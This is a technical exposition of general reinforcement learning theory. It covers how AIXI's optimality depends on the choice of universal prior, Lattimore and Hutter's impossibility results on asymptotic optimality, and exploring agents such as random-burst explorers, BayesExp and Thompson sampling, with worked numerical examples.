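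This affects the intelligence measure that Shane Legg and Hutter proposed in 2007. A policy's Legg-Hutter score is its average value over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. That average is the policy's initial value in the mixture ξ, so AIXI has the highest possible score by definition if the score and the agent use the same prior. With a different prior, AIXI can score close to the minimum, for example when it has the dogmatic prior for a computable policy whose own score is close to the minimum.

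We can also leave AIXI as it is and change the measure. If AIXI's first action is a, we can construct an environment that gives reward 0 forever after a and reward 1 forever after any other first action. If this environment has 99 percent of the weight in the score, AIXI scores at most 0.01, while every policy with a different first action scores at least 0.99. Leike and Hutter point out that for some universal prior, even doing nothing is almost the most intelligent policy.

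Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is also Pareto optimal, regardless of the choice of machine. A policy is Pareto optimal in a class of environments if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and strictly better in at least one. But Leike and Hutter showed that in the class of all computable environments, every policy is Pareto optimal.

Their proof is by contradiction. Suppose that some policy σ did at least as well as π in every environment and better in at least one. Then the two policies must choose different actions after some history that both can reach. Consider an environment that produces this history with certainty, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes π's action and 0 forever if it takes any other. Here π gets more reward than σ, which contradicts the assumption. If γ = 0.95 and the policies first differ at step 50, their initial values differ by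 0.95⁴⁹, or about 0.08. The environment only has to store one history and one action, so it is computable even if π is not.

A third construction by Leike and Hutter, the indifference prior, makes every policy Bayes-optimal. It requires a discount function with a finite lifetime m, so all weights after step m are zero. With two actions, 0 and 1, the new machine reads the first m bits of its program as a list of steps at which to swap the two actions. All 2^m lists have the same total weight. Whatever actions the agent chooses, the mixture contains every swapped version of them in equal proportion, so its forecast for the first m steps does not depend on the actions. The agent therefore has no reason to prefer any policy, and its behavior depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

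This prior has to match the agent's lifetime. If the lifetime grows while the machine stays the same, the agent again has reason to prefer some actions. Geometric discounting gives every step a positive weight, so the construction does not apply to it. The dogmatic prior also works for infinite lifetimes.

### When the horizon makes a difference

Leike and Hutter attribute these problems to discounting, which leaves a Bayesian agent too little time to explore before it has to start collecting rewards. This explains the failure with one trial at γ = 0.9, but it explains the failure under the dogmatic prior less fully. A growing horizon makes a wasted step less important, but a punishment that lasts forever takes away all the remaining value, however old the agent is. In the example with ε = 0.1, the agent estimates that departing at any time loses at least 0.15 − 0.091 = 0.059 in value, under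 any discount function.

The ergodic processes of the last section are an exception because they contain no permanent punishments. If the horizon grows without bound, testing every action eventually becomes worthwhile for the agent, whatever its prior. If the horizon is fixed, a temporary punishment is enough to deter it. At γ = 0.95, the next 90 steps carry 99 percent of the total discount weight, so an ergodic process that gives no reward for 90 steps after a departure deters the agent almost as much as one that never gives reward again.

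This guarantee applies only if the agent's class excludes permanent punishments, even when the true environment is ergodic. AIXI may be placed in an ergodic process or even a bandit, but its class still contains environments in which a wrong action leads to permanent punishment. With a dogmatic prior, it can therefore keep repeating any loop, or pulling any lever, that provides some reward.

A very short horizon can also help, as in sequence prediction. At each step the agent predicts the next bit of a fixed sequence and receives 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Let π be a policy that gets every third bit right and the others wrong. With γ = 0.9, its value is never below 0.298. An agent with the dogmatic prior for π and ε = 0.1 therefore keeps following π once it has learned the rewards π receives. It gets a third of the bits right, while random guessing would get half.

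Leike and Hutter remark that the threat of later punishment cannot deter an agent that counts only the next reward. When this agent expects π's next prediction to be wrong, it has almost nothing to lose by predicting the other bit. If that prediction is right, the agent receives a 1, which refutes the punishing environment. The agent loses nothing by ignoring later rewards, because its predictions do not affect the sequence.

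In a deterministic sequence, this agent makes only finitely many errors. Let w be the prior weight of the true environment, where the correct bit always gives a reward of 1. The agent's expected reward for the bit it predicts is at least w. If it then receives no reward, the mixture had given that outcome a probability of at most 1 − w, so the weight of the true environment grows by a factor of at least 1/(1 − w). That weight cannot exceed 1, so with w = 0.01 the agent can make at most 458 errors.

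### Is the prior to blame?

Dogmatic priors are hard to dismiss as ones nobody would choose, because there is no accepted definition of a natural universal machine. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines behind their bad priors should count as unnatural, and they hope these examples will help in the search for a natural one. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to derive a definition from how easily universal machines simulate each other, but found that the stationary distribution over machines he was looking for does not exist.

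A natural machine might be one that needs only a short translator to and from some reference machine. This would exclude the indifference prior for long lifetimes, because the bound on its extra program length is m bits for a lifetime of m steps. It would be less effective against dogmatic priors, because the translator needs only about log₂(1/ε) bits in one direction and a description of π and ε in the other, which is short if π is as simple as "always pull lever A". The requirement would also leave open which reference machine to use.

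Orseau's theorem holds for every prior with positive weights, so this reply does not avoid it. A better prior might make the agent explore for longer or handle common environments well, but some computable environment would still change after the agent stopped exploring.

The other reply is that AIXI does stop exploring, but that this is not a fault. According to the abstract of the 2013 paper, AIXI can be suboptimal in a certain sense, but its behavior is "still the most rational one". Cohen and colleagues, whose paper is about the dangers of exploring too much, likewise find it reasonable for AIXI to decide that further exploration is not worth the risk. In their example, trying action 1 again after the failure at step 100 would lower the agent's expected value by at least 0.045.

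This justifies the decision but not the long-run result, as with the bandit player who settles on the worse arm. In an online discussion of *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, a reader asks why one should not simply prefer Bayes optimality to asymptotic optimality. The answer is that how much a Bayesian agent explores and learns depends entirely on its prior, and almost every policy is Bayes-optimal for some universal prior. The agent that pulls lever A forever for 0.15 is also acting rationally by its own beliefs, so defending AIXI's behavior in practice would require defending its prior as well.

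Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic policy, Bayesian or not, is strongly asymptotically optimal in this class, so not every failure in it is due to Bayesian planning.

### How recent work describes AIXI

Leike and Hutter concluded that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, because its claim to optimality depends on the choice of machine. Recent papers differ in how much of this they mention. *Quantum AIXI* (2025) describes AIXI as Pareto-optimal and self-optimising in Hutter's sense, but in the class of all computable environments every policy is Pareto-optimal and none is self-optimising. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) more cautiously calls AIXI Bayes-optimal and incomputable. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) object instead that AIXI treats the agent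 as separate from its environment. They extend the theory to agents that are part of the world they predict and that also predict their own actions.

Genewein and colleagues, including Hutter, Legg and Orseau, give the most careful description. They write that AIXI does not achieve the highest reward in every environment, but that no other agent has a higher expected reward under the universal prior. They also acknowledge that the choice of machine may matter in practice, although many researchers treat it as irrelevant in the limit. They remark that AIXI stops exploring once it is certain enough, but how certain it must be depends on the discount. In the example with one trial, an agent with γ = 0.9 that fails at step 9 permanently stops trying the other action, even though it still assigns probability 1/12 to that action one day giving twice the reward.

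## Environments that hide a reward behind a long run of bad actions

AIXI stops exploring because it expects further tests to lose more reward than they gain. Lattimore and Hutter proved that an agent that ignores such expectations and keeps testing everything cannot fully succeed either. Their result covers all deterministic policies, Bayesian or not, in the class of all deterministic computable environments. No such policy is strongly asymptotically optimal under any computable discount function, and none is even weakly asymptotically optimal under the discount 1/(t(t+1)). For geometric discounting, they describe an agent that is weakly asymptotically optimal.

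Two of the proofs follow the same plan. In a first environment, one action is worse than the other, so an optimal policy must eventually stop taking it many times in a row. A second environment looks exactly the same to this policy, but gives a high reward to any agent that takes the worse action enough times in a row.

### Why strong optimality fails

The agent has two actions, "up" and "down", and observes only its rewards. In the first environment, μ, "up" always gives reward 1/2 and "down" always gives 0. A run of "down" is long if it covers more than a quarter of the discount weight that remains when it begins. With γ = 0.95, a long run takes at least 6 steps, no matter when it begins. Under the discount 1/(t(t+1)), a long run that begins at step t takes more than t/3 steps, so one that begins at step 3,000 takes at least 1,001 steps.

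When a long run begins, the policy's value in μ is below 3/4 × 1/2 = 3/8, so its gap is above 1/8. A strongly optimal policy can therefore make only finitely many long runs. Let T be a step after the last of them.

The second environment, ν, is identical to μ up to step T. After that, "up" still gives reward 1/2, and "down" gives 0 until the agent completes a long run of "down". From the last step of that run on, "down" gives 1 forever. The policy makes no more long runs, so it receives the same rewards as in μ, which are never more than 1/2. But an agent that switches to "down" at any later step receives 0 for at most a quarter of the remaining weight and 1 at every step after that. The optimal value is therefore at least 3/4, and the policy's gap is at least 1/4 at every step from T on.

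Shorter runs of "down" can't distinguish the two environments. With γ = 0.95, for example, an agent that tries "down" for five steps at a time gets five zeros in both, however often it repeats the test. If the agent never stops making long runs, its gap in μ keeps returning to 1/8 or more. If it does stop, its gap in ν stays at 1/4 or more. Neither environment contains a trap, because the agent can return to "up" after any run of "down", and in ν it can unlock the higher reward at any time.

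This argument holds regardless of why the policy stops, whereas Orseau's theorem depends on how a Bayesian agent weighs its options. As in Orseau's proof, the program for the second environment needs only the number T and a computable discount function, so ν is computable even if the policy is not. Lattimore and Hutter think some incomputable discount functions probably allow strong optimality, but expect these functions to be pathological.

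Leike stresses that the theorem covers only deterministic policies. At every step, a randomised policy can have a small probability of starting a long run of bad actions, and some policies of this kind are strongly asymptotically optimal under geometric discounting.

### Rewarding whatever the policy does not do

A different construction shows that no computable policy is even weakly asymptotically optimal. For a computable policy π, let the environment give a reward of 1 whenever the agent's action differs from the one π would take, and 0 otherwise. The environment's program contains the program for π, so the environment is computable too. An agent that always does the opposite of π receives 1 at every step, while π itself receives 0, so the gap between them stays at 1 forever under any discount function.

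Learning from its failures does not help π. If π switches from "up" to "down" after a hundred rewards of zero, the environment's program computes this switch too and starts rewarding "up". Legg used the same idea in 2006 to show that every computable predictor fails on some computable sequence.

If π is incomputable, the environment built from it is generally incomputable too, and the argument no longer applies. The argument also fails for a computable policy that draws true random numbers, because no program can calculate the outcome of a coin flip in advance. Lattimore and Hutter doubt that such a policy could be weakly optimal, but they leave the question open.

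They also question how much this result matters in practice. The environment that defeats π is about as complex as π and has to be built for that purpose, which most environments are not. If the environment contains other learning agents, however, each side may gain from becoming more complex than the other, without limit. Leike later described a weakly optimal agent that is limit computable. This means that a program can produce a series of guesses about the agent's next action that eventually settles on the right one, although nobody can tell from the guesses when this has happened.

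### When one test takes half a lifetime

Weak optimality allows an agent to keep running long tests forever, as long as the share of its time they take up tends to zero. Under the discount 1/(t(t+1)), long tests cannot meet this condition.

In a new version of μ, "up" pays 1/2 and "down" pays 1/4. Suppose that the policy plays "down" from step t until step 2t. At a step s during this run, the rest of the run holds a share 1 − s/(2t) of the remaining discount weight, so the gap is at least 1/4 × (1 − s/(2t)). This bound is 1/8 at the start of the run and falls to zero at the end, with an average of 1/16. The run makes up half of the agent's first 2t steps, so at step 2t the running average of the gap is at least 1/32. (Lattimore and Hutter use the cruder bound 1/64.)

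Making such runs rarer does not make the running average converge to zero. An agent might start one at step 1,000, the next at step one million and the next at step one billion. At the end of each run, that run makes up half of the agent's steps so far, and the running average is back at 1/32 or more. A weakly optimal policy can therefore make only finitely many such runs.

Let T again be a step after the last one. In the second environment, ν, everything stays the same until the agent has held "down" from some step t, no earlier than T, until step 2t. From then on, "down" pays 1. (The printed definition of ν swaps the payoffs of "up" and of "down" before the reward unlocks, but the proof uses the values given here.) The policy never completes such a run after T, so it never earns more than 1/2. An agent that switches to "down" at step t gets 1/4 over the first half of its remaining weight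 and 1 over the second half, which is worth

1/2 × 1/4 + 1/2 × 1 = 5/8.

The policy's gap is therefore at least 1/8 at every step from T on, and so is the limit of its running average.

In this construction, "down" has to give some reward before the hidden reward becomes available, because the run takes up half of the weight. If it gave 0 during the run, switching to "down" would be worth 1/2, the same as staying with "up". Any reward strictly between 0 and 1/2 during the run gives the same result with a different gap.

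### An agent that explores in bursts

Under geometric discounting, Lattimore and Hutter's own agent is weakly asymptotically optimal in this class with probability 1. Its model is the first environment, in a fixed order, that is consistent with everything it has observed. At most steps it takes the action that is optimal in the model. But at each step t, with probability 1/t, it starts a burst of exploration that lasts about log t steps. During a burst it chooses each action by a fair coin flip.

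The expected number of bursts in the first n steps is about ln n, which grows without bound but very slowly. With natural logarithms, about 14 bursts start in the first million steps, and together they last roughly 100 steps. A burst also lowers the agent's value before it begins. With γ = 0.95, 99 percent of the discount weight falls within 90 steps, so this effect is small until 90 steps before the burst. Even if we count the 90 steps before each burst, exploration affects only about 1,400 of the first million steps and about 2,100 of the first billion.

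In the environment where "up" always pays 1/2 and "down" always pays 0, half of the actions in a burst are "down" on average, so the gap at the start of a burst approaches 1/4 as bursts get longer. The agent is not strongly optimal because the gap comes close to 1/4 infinitely often, but the fraction of steps where this happens tends to zero.

In the environment with the hidden reward, the agent has to hold "down" for six steps when γ = 0.95. The probability that six coin flips all give "down" is 1/64. Infinitely many bursts last at least six steps, so the agent unlocks the reward with probability 1. But if "up" stays optimal under the agent's model, the agent needs about 20 million steps to have an even chance of finding the reward.

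An agent that explores one step at a time would probably never find the reward. Suppose that at each step t, the agent tries "down" with probability 1/t, independently of its earlier actions. To unlock the reward, it would have to choose "down" six times in a row. The probability that it ever starts such a run after step 100 is less than one in ten billion.

### Why random bursts are enough

The general proof first shows that the agent changes its model only finitely often. An environment stays ruled out once the observations rule it out, and the true environment is never ruled out. If the true environment is number 1,000 in the agent's order, the agent changes its model at most 999 times. The final model may be wrong, but it agrees with everything the agent observes.

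Suppose that the model's optimal policy is not weakly optimal in the true environment. Its gap then exceeds some fixed amount, say 0.2, at a large share of steps. Whenever these bad steps make up a tenth of the first n steps, each has a burst probability of at least 1/n, so their probabilities add up to at least a tenth. This happens again at ever larger n, where the earlier bad steps are a negligible share of the total, so the sum over all bad steps is infinite. Therefore, with probability 1, infinitely many bursts start at bad steps.

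At a bad step, the model must be wrong about something that could happen soon. With γ = 0.95, the next 45 steps carry 90 percent of the discount weight. If the model correctly predicted the results of both its own optimal policy and the truly optimal one over those steps, its value estimate for each would be off by at most 0.1, and the truly optimal policy could be better by at most 0.2. When the gap is larger than that, some sequence of at most 45 actions would produce an observation that contradicts the model.

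A burst of at least 45 steps begins with this sequence with probability at least 2^(−45), or about 3 × 10^(−14). This bound does not shrink over time, so over infinitely many such bursts the agent would contradict its model with probability 1. But nothing ever contradicts the final model, so the average gap of the model's policy must go to zero. The share of steps on which the agent departs from that policy also goes to zero, so the agent's own average gap does too.

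The proof needs the constant horizon because the burst length, log t, eventually exceeds any fixed number of steps, and because a fixed number of coin flips has a fixed probability of producing the required actions. The proof gives no useful rate of convergence. If only one sequence of 45 actions could reveal the model's error, and the agent had to take it at the start of a burst, it would need about 3.5 × 10^13 bursts on average. Since about ln n bursts occur in n steps, the number of steps needed for that many bursts would have about 15 trillion digits.

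The agent uses random numbers, but Lattimore and Hutter note that fixing suitable random sequences in advance gives a deterministic policy with the same guarantee. This policy is necessarily incomputable. Finding the first consistent environment is also incomputable, because no program can list all the computable environments and nothing else. A computer with a source of random numbers could run the agent for a smaller class that a program can list, such as finite Markov decision processes with deterministic transitions and rational rewards.

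If the agent orders environments with the simple ones first, it probably behaves much like AIXI, except that it never stops exploring. Lattimore and Hutter expected that adding bursts of exploration to AIXI would make it weakly optimal too.

The guarantee applies only to histories that the agent itself produces. If someone else had chosen its past actions and always picked "up", the agent would have no evidence about "down". The agent is therefore not self-optimizing, even if the definition requires only that the average gap converge. No policy is self-optimizing in this weaker sense in the class of all computable environments. If one were, an argument like Hutter's for ergodic processes would show that AIXI is too, which would contradict Orseau's theorem.

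### How fast the horizon may grow

Leike states that, in general, an asymptotically optimal agent must explore for an entire effective horizon, and must do so infinitely often. An agent that explores for shorter periods may miss a reward that takes longer to unlock but is still near enough to matter, and one that explores only finitely many times may miss a reward that becomes available after it stops.

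Weak optimality then depends on how long the horizon is relative to the agent's age. For a single test that lasts one half-weight horizon, the table gives the fraction of its life so far that the agent has spent on the test by the time it ends.

| Discount function | Share for a test that starts at step 10,000 | Share for a test that starts at step 100 million | Weakly optimal policy for all deterministic computable environments |
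|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric, 0.95^t | 0.13% | 0.00001% | exists (2011) |
| e^(−√t)/√t | 1.4% | 0.014% | exists (2013) |
| 1/(t(t+1)) | 50% | 50% | no deterministic one (2011) |
| 1/(t ln² t) | 99.99% | 99.999999% | no deterministic one (2013) |

In the first two rows, an agent can space its tests so that their total share goes to zero. In the third row the share never falls, and in the fourth it rises with age.

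In 2011, Lattimore and Hutter had proofs only for geometric discounting and for the discount 1/(t(t+1)). They expected the positive result to extend to discount functions whose horizon stays below a constant multiple of log t, if the bursts were longer and started with a different probability. They also believed that the negative result holds for every computable discount function whose horizon exceeds some constant multiple of t infinitely often, though they expected the proof to be "messy". They made no conjecture for horizons between log t and t, such as √t.

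Random bursts do not work for horizons much longer than log t, because the chance of finding the right actions shrinks too fast. If the horizon is half of log₂ t, coin flips produce a given sequence of that length with probability 1/√t, which is 1 percent at step 10,000. The sum of these probabilities over all t is infinite, so an agent can still expect to succeed if it starts bursts often enough. If the horizon is √t, the probability at step 10,000 is 2^(−100). The sum over all t is then finite, and the agent may never find the right sequence even if it starts a burst at every step.

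Leike reports that Lattimore settled both questions in 2013. If the horizon grows more slowly than t, a weakly optimal policy exists that also works in stochastic environments, and it explores according to a plan rather than at random. Otherwise, no deterministic policy is weakly optimal.

Lattimore and Hutter remark that avoiding the choice of a discount function makes matters worse. If we allow only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, and the agent maximises the plain sum of its rewards, all the impossibility results still hold and the positive result is lost.

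### The same horizon in ergodic processes

Hutter's theorem on Bayes-optimal agents in ergodic processes covers the discount 1/(t(t+1)) but not geometric discounting. Yet under the same 1/(t(t+1)) discount, no deterministic policy is weakly asymptotically optimal in the class of all deterministic computable environments.

As the horizon of a learning agent grows, any test of fixed length uses up a smaller share of the remaining value, but events further in the future also start to matter. These later events add little difficulty in a finite ergodic process, because the agent only has to learn a fixed number of transition probabilities and rewards. In the earlier example with two work sites, site B is ten steps away however old the agent is.

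In Lattimore and Hutter's environment, the distance to the reward grows with the agent's age, so a wasted run of "down" from step t to step 2t loses 1/8 of the maximum value at any age. No finite Markov decision process can behave like this, because the environment has to track how many times the agent has chosen "down" in a row, and that number has no upper limit.

With a fixed horizon, the required run of bad actions has a fixed length, and an agent that explores in random bursts eventually completes it. At γ = 0.99, the Bayes-optimal agent stays at site A forever, but the bursts would take the exploring agent to site B. They start at random, whether or not the agent expects to gain from them.

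## Thompson sampling and planned bursts of exploration

The agent with random bursts keeps a single model, explores no matter how much it has left to learn, and finds the right actions only by chance. An agent with a full posterior can plan its tests, or it can occasionally act as if an environment it considers unlikely were the true one. These two methods give optimality guarantees that the Bayes-optimal agent lacks, although all three update the same prior by the same rule.

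### Exploring while there is something to learn

Lattimore's *Theory of general reinforcement learning* combines AIXI with an agent that seeks information instead of reward. The combined agent, BayesExp, measures its uncertainty by the entropy of its posterior, which is the sum of w · ln(1/w) over all environments, where w is an environment's posterior weight. The entropy is zero when one environment has all the weight. A policy's expected information gain is how much the agent expects the entropy to fall if it follows that policy. BayesExp uses thresholds ε_t that decrease to zero, and at step t it proceeds as follows.

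1. It finds the policy with the highest expected information gain over the effective horizon for ε_t.
2. If this gain is above ε_t, it follows that policy for the whole horizon.
3. Otherwise it takes one Bayes-optimal action and repeats the test at the next step.

In the safe-action example from the first section, the second action either always gives reward 1, with prior probability 1 percent, or always gives reward 0. The Bayes-optimal agent with γ = 0.95 never tries it. One trial would remove all uncertainty, so its expected information gain is the entropy of the prior, 0.056. With the threshold ε_t = 1/√t, BayesExp starts a burst at step 319, when ε_t first falls below 0.056. The burst lasts 57 steps, although the agent needs only one trial of the second action. After the burst, it takes the better action forever.

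An agent that looked for surprising observations instead of information would do worse because, as Leike notes, noise would distract it. For example, a lever known to give a reward with probability 1/2 stays unpredictable forever, but pulling it provides no information about which environment is the true one.

When BayesExp does not explore, its Bayes-optimal actions are nearly optimal in the true environment. If no policy is expected to gain much information, the environments with substantial posterior weight give nearly the same forecasts for every policy, including policies the agent has never followed. For example, suppose no policy's expected gain exceeds 0.001 and the true environment has weight 0.1. A standard inequality between information and total variation distance then implies that the forecasts of the mixture and the true environment differ by at most √(0.001/0.2), or about 0.07,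 over the horizon. The agent therefore misjudges each policy's value by at most about 0.07 and loses at most about 0.14 by choosing the wrong policy.

The bursts must also take up a vanishing share of the agent's time. If the prior has finite entropy, the agent's expected information gain over its lifetime is at most that entropy. Each burst up to step t has an expected gain of at least ε_t, so the expected number of bursts is at most the prior entropy divided by ε_t. If the horizon never shrinks, none of these bursts is longer than the horizon H_t(ε_t). The expected share of time spent exploring is therefore at most the prior entropy times H_t(ε_t)/(ε_t · t). This expectation is under the agent's own beliefs. In the true environment μ, the expected share can be up to 1/w(μ) times as large.

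The table gives H_t(ε_t)/(ε_t · t), the bound for a prior entropy of 1, with ε_t = t^(−1/4).

| Discount function | Burst length at step 10,000 | Bound on share of time | Burst length at step 100 million | Bound on share of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric, 0.95^t | 45 | 4.5% | 90 | 0.009% |
| e^(−√t)/√t | 466 | 47% | 92,000 | 9.2% |
| 1/(t(t+1)) | 90,000 | none | 9.9 billion | none |

Lattimore proved that BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal in every environment of the class if the horizon never shrinks and H_t(ε_t)/ε_t grows more slowly than t. Suitable thresholds ε_t exist whenever the horizon grows more slowly than t for every fixed ε, because ε_t can decrease as slowly as necessary. When the horizon grows like √t, random bursts are too unlikely to find the right actions, but BayesExp can plan its bursts.

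A related agent, which combines the Bayes-optimal policy with an exploring policy, also has a finite-time guarantee. In *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Exploration*, Lattimore and Hutter (2014) bounded the number of steps on which this agent does badly. No agent can have a substantially better bound in the worst case, and theirs makes fewer mistakes in easier environments.

### Drawing an environment from the posterior

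At step t, a Thompson sampling agent draws one environment at random, with probabilities equal to the posterior weights. It follows the optimal policy of that environment for one effective horizon, H_t(ε_t), and then draws again, without measuring information at any point. As before, the thresholds ε_t decrease to zero.

William Thompson proposed Thompson sampling for bandits in 1933. Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun suggested it for general environments in 2010, with a new draw at every step, but their convergence proof required a finite class and strong assumptions about the posterior. Leike and colleagues instead followed Malcolm Strens's suggestion to keep each draw for about as many steps as the agent needs to plan ahead.

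Leike, Lattimore and colleagues explain in *On Thompson Sampling and Asymptotic Optimality* that a Bayes-optimal agent averages over environments and then finds the best policy for the average, whereas Thompson sampling finds the best policy for each environment and then chooses among these policies at random. In the safe-action example, 1 percent of the agent's draws lead it to try the second action. With γ = 0.95 and ε_t fixed at 0.05 for simplicity, each draw lasts 59 steps, so the agent first tries the second action after about 5,800 steps on average. If that action gives no reward, the agent keeps taking it until the 59 steps are over.

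This persistence is wasteful here, but other environments require it. In the environment where "up" gives a reward of 1/2 and six steps of "down" in a row unlock a reward of 1, suppose the agent assigns the hidden reward a probability of 1 percent. An agent that drew a new environment at every step would have to draw the one with the hidden reward six times in a row, which has a probability of 10^(−12), while an agent that keeps its draw for 59 steps would have to draw it only once.

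A dogmatic prior cannot stop this agent from exploring either. With ε = 0.1 in the earlier construction, one draw in eleven comes from the original mixture, which has no special punishment for leaving the prescribed policy.

### Why the sampled policy becomes nearly optimal

Leike and colleagues prove that Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean for every countable class of environments. Leike first gives an intuition for deterministic environments, in which the agent can draw three kinds of environment:

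- The drawn environment's optimal policy is also nearly optimal in the true environment. Following it loses almost nothing.
- The drawn environment promises too much. Its policy earns less than it predicts, which counts as evidence against it.
- The drawn environment promises too little. Its policy may earn exactly what it predicts, so following it reveals no error. But when the agent draws a better environment, it earns more than the pessimistic one considered possible.

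In the third case, a Bayes-optimal agent can get stuck because it may never follow the better policy. Thompson sampling keeps drawing the true environment because that environment's posterior weight does not go to zero.

With random rewards, a bad result may just be bad luck, so the general proof takes a different route.

**The posterior converges.** Under the mixture's forecast, the expected next weight of each environment equals its present weight. In the first section's example with environments A and B, a payout has probability 0.6 and raises the weight of A from 1/2 to 2/3, while a failure lowers it to 1/4, so the expected weight is still 1/2. By Doob's theorem, the weights converge with probability 1. From some point on, a finite set of environments therefore holds nearly all the weight, and their weights hardly change.

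**The remaining environments eventually make nearly the same forecasts about what the agent will see.** By the Blackwell–Dubins theorem, the mixture's forecasts under the agent's own policy converge to those of the true environment. Since this holds whichever environment is true, the posterior-weighted average distance between each environment's forecast and the mixture's also goes to zero in mean. Otherwise the agent would still expect to see evidence that distinguishes the environments, and the posterior would not have converged.

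**The environments also give similar results under each other's optimal policies.** The agent chooses at random among these optimal policies. Suppose that every environment in the finite set always has a weight of at least 0.1. The horizon from the current step may include one new draw, so the agent follows any given one of their policies throughout it with probability at least 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. If two environments differed by 0.02 in the results of that policy, they would differ by at least 0.0002 in the results of the agent's own policy. So once they differ by less than 0.0002 under the agent's own policy, they differ by less than 0.02 under each of the optimal policies.

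**A sampled policy is therefore nearly optimal.** Let ρ be the environment the agent draws and μ the true one. Suppose that rewards beyond the horizon contribute at most 0.01 to any value. Then the value of each environment's optimal policy differs by at most 0.03 between ρ and μ. The policy that is optimal in μ loses at most 0.03 when evaluated in ρ. The sampled policy is optimal in ρ, so its value there is at least as high. It loses at most another 0.03 when evaluated in μ, so it is within 0.06 of the optimum in the true environment.

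The probability that any of these conditions fails becomes arbitrarily small after enough time, so the gap goes to zero in probability, and hence in mean. In recoverable environments, with a suitable discount function, this convergence also implies that Thompson sampling has sublinear regret. The proof gives no rate of convergence, because nobody knows in general how long the posterior takes to settle.

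The third step fails for a Bayes-optimal agent because it may have zero probability of following the policy that is optimal in the true environment. A little randomness is enough to fix this. Leike and colleagues point out that if the class contains the Bayes mixture itself, the prior can give the mixture a weight of 99 percent, and this weight never changes. Thompson sampling then follows the Bayes-optimal policy after 99 percent of its draws. The theorem still applies because the remaining draws supply the evidence that a purely Bayes-optimal agent never collects.

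### Tests that take most of a lifetime

The theorem holds for every discount function, including those for which no deterministic policy is weakly optimal. The proof needs no limit on the horizon because the Blackwell–Dubins theorem covers the agent's entire future. Optimality in mean also limits the probability of a long test but not its length.

Under the discount 1/(t(t+1)), an effective horizon with ε = 0.1 runs from step t to step 10t. In the earlier class of environments, action 0 always gives a reward of 1/2, and action 1 starts to give a reward of 1 at an unknown step i, or never does. If action 1 never gives a reward in the true environment, but the agent samples an environment in which it already does, the agent takes action 1 until the horizon ends and receives no reward.

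After a failed test that ends at step s, the environments with a reward still to come have a total weight of 1/(s + 3), as before. Each failure therefore makes another test less likely at any given draw, and the expected gap goes to zero. But the weight stays the same until the next test, so the probability of starting one is close to 1/(s + 3) at each late draw, and the agent eventually starts one with probability 1. When that test ends, it has taken up at least nine tenths of the agent's steps so far, and the running average of the gap is at least 0.2.

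This happens infinitely often, so Thompson sampling is optimal in mean in this class but not weakly optimal. This result does not conflict with Lattimore and Hutter's impossibility theorem, which concerns weak optimality and deterministic policies. The Bayes-optimal agent can return to action 0 after a single failed trial and is strongly optimal here. Leike and colleagues left open whether Thompson sampling is weakly optimal. The example answers this only for discount functions like 1/(t(t+1)), not for those with shorter horizons.

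### A door that stays locked

Under geometric discounting, Thompson sampling is not strongly optimal. In an example by Leike and colleagues, the agent receives a reward of 1/2 for every step it stays at home. It can also walk to a side room and try a door there. In environment ν_k, the door opens after step k and leads to a higher reward, while in ν_∞ it stays locked forever. Walking and trying the door give no reward.

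Suppose ν_∞ is the true environment. Environments in which the door opens later remain possible no matter how often the agent finds it locked. Their weights never fall below their prior values, so with probability 1 the agent again and again draws such an environment and walks to the side room.

From the side room, the agent's best option is to go straight home, which takes one step without reward and has value γ/2. But every drawn environment that led the agent to the side room also leads it on to the door, so the agent takes at least two steps without reward and its value is at most γ²/2. The gap between the optimal value and the agent's value is therefore at least (γ − γ²)/2, which is 0.045 at γ = 0.9. Since the agent reaches the side room infinitely often, the gap does not converge to zero.

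This argument depends on the side room. At home, just before a draw, a 1 percent chance of leaving for the door lowers the value by at most 0.005, because the value averages over the possible draws. This part of the gap shrinks as the chance shrinks. In the side room, the agent has already made the draw, so the loss is the same however unlikely the draw was.

Leike expects that drawing a new environment at every step could make Thompson sampling strongly optimal under strong assumptions about the discount function, but considers this very inefficient in practice.

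### A hundred arms and one safe choice

Thompson sampling can lose a lot of reward before it becomes optimal. Suppose a bandit has a safe arm that pays 0.99 and 100 uncertain arms, one of which pays 1 while the rest pay 0. Each uncertain arm is equally likely to be the good one. Leike and colleagues give the general construction, with n uncertain arms.

At γ = 0.9, a player who tries the uncertain arms one pull at a time finds the good one after j failures with probability 1/100 for each j from 0 to 99. The value of this search is

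(1 + γ + γ² + … + γ^99)/100 = 0.10,

compared with 0.99 for the safe arm. The Bayes-optimal player therefore takes the safe arm forever. After some failures the remaining search is shorter, so a search worth starting would also be worth finishing, and no partial search does better.

In each of the 100 environments, however, the optimal policy pulls the arm that pays 1. Thompson sampling never chooses the safe arm and tries about 50 of the others on average, or n/2 in general. If each draw lasts 29 steps, which is the horizon for ε = 0.05, the initial value is about 0.01. On average, Thompson sampling loses about 1,400 units of reward before finding the good arm.

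The Bayes-optimal player loses 0.01 per step forever, so after about 144,000 steps its total loss matches that of the player who searches. At γ = 0.9, rewards that late have practically no weight, but the player who searches still does better by the standard of asymptotic optimality.

### Which experiments each agent makes

If we add an arm that gives reward 0 but shows the number of the good arm, Thompson sampling never pulls it, because that arm is not optimal in any single environment. A Bayes-optimal player with γ = 0.999 pulls it immediately, because knowing the good arm's number from the next step on is worth 0.999. BayesExp also pulls it in any burst of fewer than 99 steps, because no other action would reveal as much in that time.

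Leike and colleagues cite a result by Lattimore and Csaba Szepesvári that shows the same weakness in linear bandits, where the arms' rewards depend on shared unknown parameters. The most efficient exploration in these bandits can require pulling arms that the player already knows are inferior.

BayesExp has the opposite fault. Suppose an action pays either 0.1 or 0.2, each with probability 1/2, while a safe action pays 0.5. Testing the uncertain action gives an information gain of ln 2, or about 0.69, so BayesExp tests it once the threshold falls below that. Thompson sampling never tests it, because the safe action pays more either way. BayesExp learns to predict the results of all policies, including those it has no reason to follow, whereas Thompson sampling investigates only policies that might be optimal.

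### When the environment contains other learners

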